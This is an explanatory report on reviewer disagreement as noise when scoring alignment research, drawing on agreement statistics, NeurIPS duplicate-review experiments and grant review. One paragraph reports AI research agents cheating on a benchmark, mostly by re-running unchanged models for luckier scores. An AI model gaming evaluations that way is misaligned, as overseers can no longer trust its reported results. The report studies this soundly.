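# Reviewer disagreement as measurement noise in scores of alignment research quality

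## How expert reviewers score alignment research, and how their agreement is measured

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of its results can be tested directly. For example, anyone with the model can check whether a training method lowers the rate at which the model gives in to harmful requests. Other results have no such test, such as an argument that a scheme for supervising AI systems would fail against a deceptive model, a proposed set of experiments, or an explanation of what some component inside a model does. To judge such work, people mostly ask other researchers to score it.

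Reviewers often disagree, which makes it harder to tell whether research done with AI help is better or worse than research done without it. When reviewers' scores are the only measure, the comparison is a difference between two averages, and the disagreement makes both averages uncertain. Statisticians treat this disagreement as measurement noise, like the scatter in repeated readings from an instrument, and most of their tools for it come from psychology and educational testing. These tools suit some causes of disagreement better than others. Tiredness and settled views about what alignment research is for both cause disagreement, but a tired reviewer may score the same work differently next week, while a reviewer with a settled view probably won't.

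Below, a write-up is any piece of research that reviewers score, such as a paper, proposal, argument or analysis. Write-ups are assisted if people produced them with the help of AI systems, and unassisted if people produced them without it.

### Work that has no test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

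They argue that alignment has more fuzzy tasks than AI capabilities research, because alignment researchers can't observe the thing they care about. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers can't put a very capable model somewhere dangerous to see whether it would turn on its users, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), and then have to judge how informative those measurements are. For example, they can measure how accurately a probe picks out deceptive statements, but they have to judge whether it has detected deception or only something that goes along with deception in the test set.

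Conceptual arguments are harder to test. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating it. They therefore have experts score the arguments rather than the conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, for example, can often agree on whether a given objection to it is relevant. The experts read a position and a critique of it, then score the critique for centrality, strength, correctness and clarity, among other things, and give it an overall score. The dataset holds 951 scored critiques, some of them on AI safety.

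Research proposals are a third case, since their value lies mostly in experiments that nobody has run yet. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on AI agents that come up with research ideas, two experts scored 50 AI-generated proposals. Their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean that you could predict one expert's scores exactly from the other's.

An Anthropic study of August 2026 shows what a comparison looks like when no reviewer has to grade anything. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents that ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8 the job of curing small open-weight models of ten faults. Among the faults were deception, sycophancy (caving to what the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Each agent proposed a training method, trained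 the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each safety benchmark the evaluator calculated how much of the available improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a ceiling of 1 has closed half the gap. The agent's total score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark at its baseline scored zero.

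As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The team implemented each idea and evaluated it the same way. On all seven faults, the best agent method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and it did so after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it.

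Still, the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of an idea, although language models graded some of the benchmark answers and the scores were noisy. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post on the same work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reports 39 confirmed attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Noise of this sort is easy to study because anyone can run the evaluation again, whereas a reviewer who rereads a proposal remembers the first reading. But benchmarks are limited in scope. The team warns in the post that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is where reviewers' scores are useful.

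### The basic comparison

Without a benchmark, researchers usually study AI assistance by comparing reviewers' scores for assisted and unassisted write-ups. Ideally, the write-ups address the same questions and the AI help is randomly assigned. The researchers remove names and anything else that reveals the source, and several reviewers score each write-up. The measured difference is the average score for assisted work minus the average for unassisted work.

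A medical study follows this plan closely and reports the reliability figures that most studies leave out. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior UK diabetes clinicians and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 answer the same patient questions about glucose sensor readings, which gave 144 answers from each source. Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who had written it, and none scored their own answers. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58, with an estimated difference of 0.782 points (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.872). The study compares AI alone with people alone, whereas a study of assistance would compare people with AI to people without it, but the arithmetic is the same.

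The blinding was weak, since the clinicians guessed correctly in 80.7% of the ratings when Guo and colleagues asked them to identify the source of each answer. Length may have helped them, because the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73. Cooper and colleagues also hid the source of each critique from their raters, but concede that it was often obvious when a language model had written one. Reviewers who recognise AI text can score it higher or lower for that reason, perhaps without meaning to, and this changes the measured difference between AI and human work.

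To see where the noise comes in, it helps to split a single score, given by one reviewer to one write-up, into parts:

score = overall mean + assistance effect + write-up quality + reviewer severity + remaining disagreement

The overall mean is the average score of unassisted work. The assistance effect, which the study aims to estimate, applies only to assisted write-ups. Write-up quality is how far a write-up falls above or below the average of its own group. Reviewer severity is a constant shift in a reviewer's scores, as when some reviewers score everything a point lower than their colleagues. Remaining disagreement is everything else, including a reviewer's particular liking for a write-up, views that come with the reviewer's research school (a group with shared standards for good alignment work), and repeat noise, the variation that would appear if the same reviewer scored the same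 write-up twice. These sources can't be separated when each reviewer scores each write-up only once.

Guo and colleagues fitted a statistical model of nearly this form. It had terms for the answer's source, the patient case and the reviewing clinician, but none for the individual answer. Three scores of the same answer therefore counted almost as separate pieces of evidence, and the confidence interval is probably a little too narrow. The conclusion doesn't depend on this omission. When the team averaged the three scores first and compared matched pairs of answers, the median difference was 0.82.

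To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose reviewers score on a 10-point scale, the overall mean is 5 and the true assistance effect is 0.5 points. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1 for write-up quality, 0.5 for reviewer severity and 1.5 for remaining disagreement. An assisted write-up that is one point better than its group average goes to a reviewer who typically scores 0.7 points low but likes this one 0.4 points more than expected. Its score is 5 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 6.2.

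When two of these reviewers score the same write-up, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. That is four times the assistance effect, so a small study can easily miss the effect.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between write-ups. In the invented study one reviewer's scores have a reliability of either 0.4 or 0.33, depending on whether severity counts as an error:

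- Severity ignored: 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4
- Severity counted: 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.33

If the same reviewers score every write-up, a harsh one lowers every score alike and the ranking doesn't change, so 0.4 is the right agreement figure. If different write-ups go to different reviewers, only some authors get the harsh one, so the right figure is 0.33. Reviewer severity cancels out of the measured difference between assisted and unassisted write-ups as long as each reviewer scores equal numbers of both.

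### Four ways to measure agreement

In real studies, these variances are unknown, so researchers estimate reviewer agreement from a table of scores, mostly using four statistics.

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret but doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two reviewers who each approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the write-ups.

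Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of approval:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were paired at random. It can also count a small difference between scores as less disagreement than a large one, which matters on a 10-point scale.

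The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of numerical scores, meaning the share of their variance that lies between write-ups. It has two main versions. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in reviewers' severity as error (0.33 in the invented study), and the consistency version ignores them (0.4). An ordinary correlation between two reviewers, such as the 0.56 for the scored proposals, also ignores severity, so it is more comparable to the consistency version.

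*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI agents, explains when each agreement statistic is appropriate. Cohen's kappa requires the same two reviewers for every item. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of reviewers, who can change from item to item, and tolerates missing scores. The intraclass correlation is for continuous scales. Most published work is careless about these requirements, if Caban's survey of 55 papers is a guide. Of those papers, 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. By Caban's count, about 80% gave none, an incomplete one, or one that didn't fit the design. This second count is uncertain, because when three language models repeated the coding, the four sets of answers, including Caban's, ranged from 61% to 84%.

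This example shows how the statistics behave when two reviewers judge two batches of ten write-ups as sound or unsound. In the mixed batch, they both accept four, both reject four and disagree on two. In the mostly sound batch, they both accept eight and disagree on two. In both batches, each reviewer accepts one of the two disputed write-ups. The table adds a fifth statistic, the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently.

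| | Mixed batch | Mostly sound batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept / both reject / split | 4 / 4 / 2 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the mixed batch, each reviewer accepts half the write-ups, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the mostly sound batch, each accepts nine out of ten, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is higher than the reviewers' actual agreement, so kappa is negative. Chance agreement under AC1 is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for the same batch, because AC1's chance estimate falls as one verdict becomes more common, while kappa's rises.

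### When the statistics conflict

The mostly sound batch resembles a real case. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with AI-written reviews of the same papers. They split the reviews into single criticisms and had 45 scientists judge them. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. In 84.7% of 568 cases, the two scientists agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81. On a popular scale that Kim and colleagues print beside their figures, that kappa counts as "slight" agreement and that AC1 as "almost perfect" agreement.

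Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the kappa paradox, the tendency of kappa to fall sharply when one verdict is much more common than the other, and they use AC1 as their main measure. AC1 seems right for measuring how often a second scientist would return the same verdict, but it is too generous as a measure of whether scientists can tell good criticisms from bad ones. The published figures are consistent with each scientist rejecting roughly one criticism in ten. If so, the two scientists agreed that most criticisms were fine, but of the criticisms that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only about one in eight.

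The low kappa for human criticisms is a warning for comparisons of assisted and unassisted work, which depend on telling write-ups apart. Kappa is still useful despite the paradox, because it carries information that percent agreement lacks. The scientists agreed on 87.6% of AI-written criticisms, hardly more than for human ones, yet kappa was higher, at 0.47. Judged by kappa, they were much better at picking out the same bad AI criticisms than the same bad human ones.

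Percent agreement can also make a panel look less reliable than Krippendorff's alpha does. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers voted on which of two AI-generated research ideas was better. When more than one expert judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, little better than a coin toss, yet alpha was around 0.60. If every vote had been a win or a loss, 56.8% agreement would have capped alpha at about 0.14. But experts could also declare ties, which the analysis counted as half a vote for each side, and alpha would be much higher if its calculation treated a tie as partial agreement with a vote for either side.

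The popular labels don't settle such conflicts. Caban points out that they come from behavioural science and have no special standing for AI evaluation, and proposes minimum alphas that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores that concern safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. A panel can fall short of fixed cut-offs like these through no fault of its own.

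### Reliability depends on the write-ups as well as the reviewers

The numerator of reliability is the variance in quality between write-ups, so reliability can fall even when reviewers are no noisier. If the variance in quality in the invented study fell from 1 to 0.25, as it might if every write-up came from an experienced researcher, and the reviewers stayed the same, reliability with severity counted would fall from 0.33 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.11.

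Alpha can be low even when raters agree closely, if the items they score vary little. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) gives a possible example, in which experts scored counselling sessions. In one collection, pairs of experts gave the same overall score 42% of the time and came within one point of each other 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.24. In a collection from school counselling, the matching figures were similar, at 47% and 97%, but alpha was 0.52. The paper attributes the low alpha to too little variation among the sessions in the first collection. There were only six of them, so 0.24 is a rough estimate, but the pattern is what the formula for alpha predicts.

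A reliability figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to reliability in another. Submissions to an open workshop include some very weak ones, and reviewers will agree about those. A study that gives competent researchers the same question, half of them with AI help, excludes these easy cases, so its reliability will be lower even with the same reviewers.

In the diabetes study, the intraclass correlation for one clinician's overall score was 0.272 over all 288 answers. Guo and colleagues also calculated it within each group, where it was only 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers (the difference between those two values was not statistically significant). The pooled figure is higher because the chatbot's answers scored about 0.78 points above the rest. Two equal groups that far apart add 0.78² / 4, or about 0.15, to the variance between answers, and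 the intraclass correlation doesn't separate that from differences in quality within a group. In the terms of the score equation, the pooled figure counts the assistance effect as part of write-up quality. The clinicians scoring the answers agreed to some extent that the chatbot's were better, but they hardly agreed at all on which clinician's answer was better than another's.

If a study reports one reliability figure pooled across groups, that figure may mostly reflect the difference between the groups, which is the study's main result. Reliability within each group is a better measure of how well reviewers can judge a single write-up.

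### Averaging several reviewers

The usual remedy for a noisy reviewer is to add more reviewers and average. If the reviewers err independently, averaging *k* of them leaves the variance in quality untouched and divides the error variance by *k*. In the invented study with severity counted, the error variance is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Three reviewers bring it down to 0.67, and the reliability of their average is 1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.6. The Spearman-Brown formula states the same thing without needing the variances. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer, then

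reliability of the average of *k* reviewers = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For the invented study it gives these values:

| Reviewers per write-up | Severity ignored | Severity counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The gains in reliability from adding reviewers shrink quickly. Going from one reviewer to three takes two more readings of every write-up and adds 0.27 to the reliability in the right-hand column, while going from five to eight takes three more and adds 0.09.

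The diabetes study reports the intraclass correlation for both one clinician and the average of three, so its figures can be used to check the Spearman-Brown formula. For the overall score, the correlation for one clinician was 0.272. The formula predicts (3 × 0.272) / (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.528 for three, and Guo and colleagues report 0.529, a difference due to rounding. The formula also works for the separate qualities. The correlation for empathy rises from 0.324 to 0.590, as predicted, and the correlation for clinical accuracy rises from 0.087 to 0.223, against a prediction of 0.222.

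The match confirms only that the arithmetic is right, because both versions of the intraclass correlation come from the same variance estimates, and converting one to the other is equivalent to applying the Spearman-Brown formula. It doesn't show whether three other clinicians would do as well, and a panel of six people provides little evidence about that.

Clinical accuracy is the quality on which one would most want experts to agree, but it had the lowest reliability of the six, 0.223 even after averaging three clinicians' scores. Guo and colleagues attributed the modest agreement to the variability of expert judgement on complex written answers. Reliability may also have been low because the scores were bunched together, leaving little difference between answers for the clinicians to distinguish.

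The formula can be rearranged to give the number of reviewers a study needs. With the pooled single-reviewer reliability of 0.272, a study needs 11 clinicians per answer to reach a reliability of 0.8. For the clinicians' own answers, where one reviewer's reliability was 0.045, it needs about 85, more than any study of this kind will recruit.

All of this holds only for errors that differ between reviewers. If all the reviewers make the same mistake, averaging their scores does not remove it, and kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation cannot detect it. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors in alignment research in particular, because they think human judgement is systematically flawed on some of the field's fuzzy tasks.

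## How often independent panels disagree in conference and grant review

The reliability figures above come from studies with one panel each, so they can't show directly whether other reviewers would have reached the same verdicts. That requires giving the same work to two separate panels, which doubles the reviewing, and organisers rarely do it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did it in 2014 and 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) counts these as the only direct measurements of how often a conference's decisions would change with different reviewers.

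### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers, also at random, into two committees. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a paper and help decide on it, by hand so that each committee covered the whole field. Each committee gave a paper at least three reviewers, read the authors' reply and reached its own decision. Both committees completed 166 papers:

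| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The actual rate was only about a third lower.

Kappa gives nearly the same answer. It and the correlation that follows are calculations made here from the four counts in the table, and neither is a figure that Cortes and Lawrence report for the experiment. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers (25.9%) and committee 2 accepted 44 (26.5%), so:

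- Observed agreement: (22 + 101) / 166 = 0.741
- Chance agreement: 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735 = 0.613
- Kappa: (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

Kappa counts a paper that just missed the cut in one committee and just made it in the other as a full disagreement. A correlation between the committees' underlying judgements avoids this. Suppose each committee places every paper on a continuous scale of quality, the judgements are normally distributed, and each committee accepts every paper above its own cut-off. The committees would have about 11 accepted papers in common if their judgements were unrelated, and 43 if their judgements were identical. A correlation of about 0.53 produces the 22 in the table. Cortes and Lawrence also measured the correlation between the two committees' average scores and got 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, so assuming normal judgements introduces little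 error.

Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and committee 2 accepted 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. At that rate, about half of the conference programme would have changed with a second set of reviewers. This figure depends on a few dozen papers, however, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

### The 2021 repeat

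By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. The programme chairs repeated the experiment that year, again duplicating a random tenth of the papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). For each of these papers, they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random between the two copies. The committees didn't know that a second copy existed.

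The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers analyzed, or 23.0%. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would be expected to produce disagreement on 35.1%. Kappa was 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that reviewing was still very noisy but had not become noisier as the conference grew.

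Many of these splits were narrow. Area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to move up or down, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if these near misses count as agreement. The program chairs also showed some area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. The area chair stood by the original decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The answers cover only 99 of the 203 papers, and the area chairs who replied may have been the more careful ones.

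Most of the 2021 paper's practical advice concerns selectivity. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the results for stricter and looser versions of the conference:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Reduction compared with a lottery | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or highlights | 3.1% | 5.8% | 8% | 88.8% |
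| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 25% | 63.2% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Actual decisions plus rejects that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

Raw disagreement is lowest in the strictest version, but only because both committees reject nearly everything. They would have picked 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore warn that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, while a less selective one would gain little. A study of whether AI help produces more top-rated alignment papers would have the same problem, because it would rely on the verdicts that reviewers are least able to reproduce.

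In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and for 50 papers they replied only on that copy. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so replying on just one copy can explain very few of the 203 split decisions, but milder neglect is harder to spot. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that neglect helps explain why the committees accepted only 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others, a gap too large to put down to chance. The committees also accepted more originals (206, or 23.4%) than duplicates (195, or 22.1%), but with 203 split decisions, a gap of 11 papers could easily arise by chance.

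Withdrawals bias the 23.0% disagreement rate downward. Authors withdrew 118 duplicated papers after seeing the first reviews, and the rate counts these papers as agreements. Excluding them, Huang gets 203 / 764 = 26.6%.

### How much of a score is the reviewer's own opinion

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a 2014 score came from the paper and how much from the reviewer, using a model that the conference had fitted to adjust for harsh and lenient reviewers. The variance was 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for individual reviewers' opinions. With severity removed, opinion makes up 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the variance in scores. The claim that half of a conference score is subjective comes from this estimate.

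Cortes and Lawrence's model probably overstates how closely individual reviewers agree. They point out that it predicts a correlation of 0.50, close to the 0.55 they measured between committees. But the predicted correlation is between two individual reviewers, and the measured one is between averages of at least three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75, about three standard errors above the measured value. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer. Their simulation also overestimates agreement. It predicts that about 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun, but only about half were. They attribute this difference to the small sample and to simplifications in the simulation.

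Huang does the same conversion for 2021, when the committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. The result is 0.26 if each paper had four reviewers, as seems likely, or 0.32 if it had three. Huang suggests that models fitted to ordinary conference scores give higher figures because reviewers of the same paper read each other's reviews and move closer together before the scores are final. The models can't separate this convergence from shared recognition of quality. Separating them requires a second committee that took no part in the discussion. About 0.3 is therefore a safer estimate than 0.5 for one conference reviewer's score.

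### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers for having long reference lists, whose decisions would be perfectly consistent and worthless. They also see a benefit in some inconsistency, because committees that always make the same mistakes would keep shutting out the same kind of paper.

To see whether the scores picked out good work, they counted citations seven years later, on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers didn't dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many published elsewhere. For these the correlation was 0.22, weak but clearly above zero. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than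 all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. The committees chose papers mainly by score, so accepted papers' scores vary less than rejected papers' scores, which shrinks any correlation with citations. The 584 rejected papers that the search missed may also differ from those it found, and citations depend partly on where a paper finally appears. Still, reviewers' scores barely predicted which accepted papers other researchers would go on to use.

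Among accepted papers, reviewers' other answers correlated slightly better with citations. Their judgment of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at 0.16, and their confidence in their own review correlated at 0.25, the highest of the three. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written. If they are right, a language model could raise reviewers' confidence by making a write-up clearer without improving the research.

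### Authors disagree about their own papers

The noise is harder to blame on reviewers who are rushed or outside their speciality when co-authors also disagree about their own papers. For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed authors at the same 2021 conference and asked those with more than one submission to rank them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they put them in opposite orders 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

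Co-authors who judged by coin toss would disagree 50% of the time. If judgements are normally distributed, disagreeing 32% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between two co-authors, roughly the same as between two NeurIPS committees. The 0.54 figure is this report's own calculation, which treats the papers as a random draw. Joint papers probably differ less in quality than submissions in general, which would make them harder to rank.

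Rastogi and colleagues take this disagreement between co-authors as a reason to doubt that papers have a single true quality, since authors would be the people most likely to know it. They acknowledge that the survey has limits. Authors submitted only 35.5% of the possible rankings, and they had reasons to overrate their work. They gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance at a conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions. Co-authors may also rank papers differently because each favors the one they contributed to most, in which case the disagreement would reflect self-interest rather than unclear quality. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

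*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, explains that the organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, used authors' rankings of their own papers to flag poor reviews. Rastogi and colleagues had objected to an earlier proposal to adjust review scores to fit an author's ranking, because it treated that ranking as a gold standard. Using a ranking to prompt a second look at a review depends less on the ranking being accurate, but the disagreement between co-authors is still a reason for caution.

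### Conference data from 2025 and 2026

No conference appears to have repeated the two-committee design since 2021. NeurIPS has more recently designed an experiment that compares reviewers who work alone with reviewers who can consult a language model. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which reviewers had access to the model. The experiment will give evidence about AI help with reviewing, but not about how often a second committee would disagree.

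Most recent figures come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Huang used reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee for each year's papers, and estimates that 20–25% of decisions would change. Assuming four reviewers, the simulation underestimated disagreement in the 2021 experiment, giving 21.9% where the real committees had 26.6%. Huang found no robust trend over the nine years. Disagreement seemed to rise slowly when the number of reviewers was held at two, but about two-thirds of the rise disappeared when the analysis included withdrawn papers. Huang is an independent researcher, and the preprint describes its headline estimates as exploratory.

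Agreement between individual ICLR reviewers is lower still. For the 2026 conference, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers of the same paper, over 112,180 pairs and before authors had replied. *DeepInstructor* (2026) examines a similarly sized set of ICLR papers, scored on a scale with two-point steps. Only 33.9% of reviewer pairs gave the same score, while 46.3% differed by one step and 19.7% by two or more. On about half of the papers, at least two reviewers were two or more steps apart.

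Many papers score close to the acceptance cut-off, so a one-step change in one reviewer's score can reverse a decision. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as if it had accepted the papers with the highest average scores. Under this model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one step.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026; a different Guo from the one in the diabetes study) compared one reviewer's score with the average of the other two across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions. The correlation was 0.20, which implies about 0.15 between two individual reviewers. Guo also cites a correlation of 0.41 between two reviewers at ICLR 2025. Reviewers may have become less consistent, but these numbers can't establish that. The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from first-round scores, while Huang's similar estimate for 2025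 (a reliability of 0.43) comes from final scores, after discussion has drawn reviewers together. The rating scale also changed.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that they judge papers well. In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that scores from two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correlated at 0.49, while scores from two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14. The models agreed much less with the humans, at 0.26 and 0.12, than with each other. The models might have agreed because they were better judges than the humans or because they shared the same habits, and the correlations don't show which.

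### Grant review

Grant reviewers judge research that hasn't been done yet, so their task is closer to scoring an alignment proposal than a conference reviewer's is. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them.

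The NIH had funded every application in the study, some at once and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The applications therefore varied little in quality, which made a low alpha likely, as in the German counselling sessions. The study is good evidence that reviewers can't separate very good applications from good ones, but its results may not hold for the whole range of applications.

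Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. A reviewer who found more faults gave a worse score, but two reviewers who found the same number might give very different scores. Part of the disagreement therefore came from how reviewers used the scoring scale rather than how they read the application.

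Other funders report somewhat better agreement. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement between reviewers of proposals to a European Union scheme, and attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that reviewers could pick out the best ones.

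In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, whatever the reviewers' expertise. Some of this difference is due to chance agreement, which is high when reviewers turn down most applications. At NeurIPS in 2021, the second committee reversed 14.9% of rejections and 50.6% of acceptances. A lottery would have reversed 22.7% and 77.3% respectively, so both rates were about a third lower than chance. Relative to chance, the NeurIPS committees agreed no better on bad papers than on good ones.

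It is also hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether disagreement was linked to reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area and other factors. Several of the links were statistically significant, but most of the effects were small. A funder that picked reviewers by these characteristics would still have most of the noise.

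### Evaluations without a decision

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research instead of publishing it, works more like a study that scores alignment write-ups. It has no acceptance cut-off. Usually two experts give each paper a percentile from 0 to 100, relative to all the serious work in the same area that they have come across in the past three years. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analysed 95 evaluations of 49 papers, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516 for the overall score. Agreement varied a lot with the question:

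| Quality scored | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Methods | 0.540 |
| Overall assessment | 0.516 |
| Real-world relevance | 0.401 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.343 |
| Logic and communication | 0.311 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.191 |
| Open and replicable science | 0.030 |

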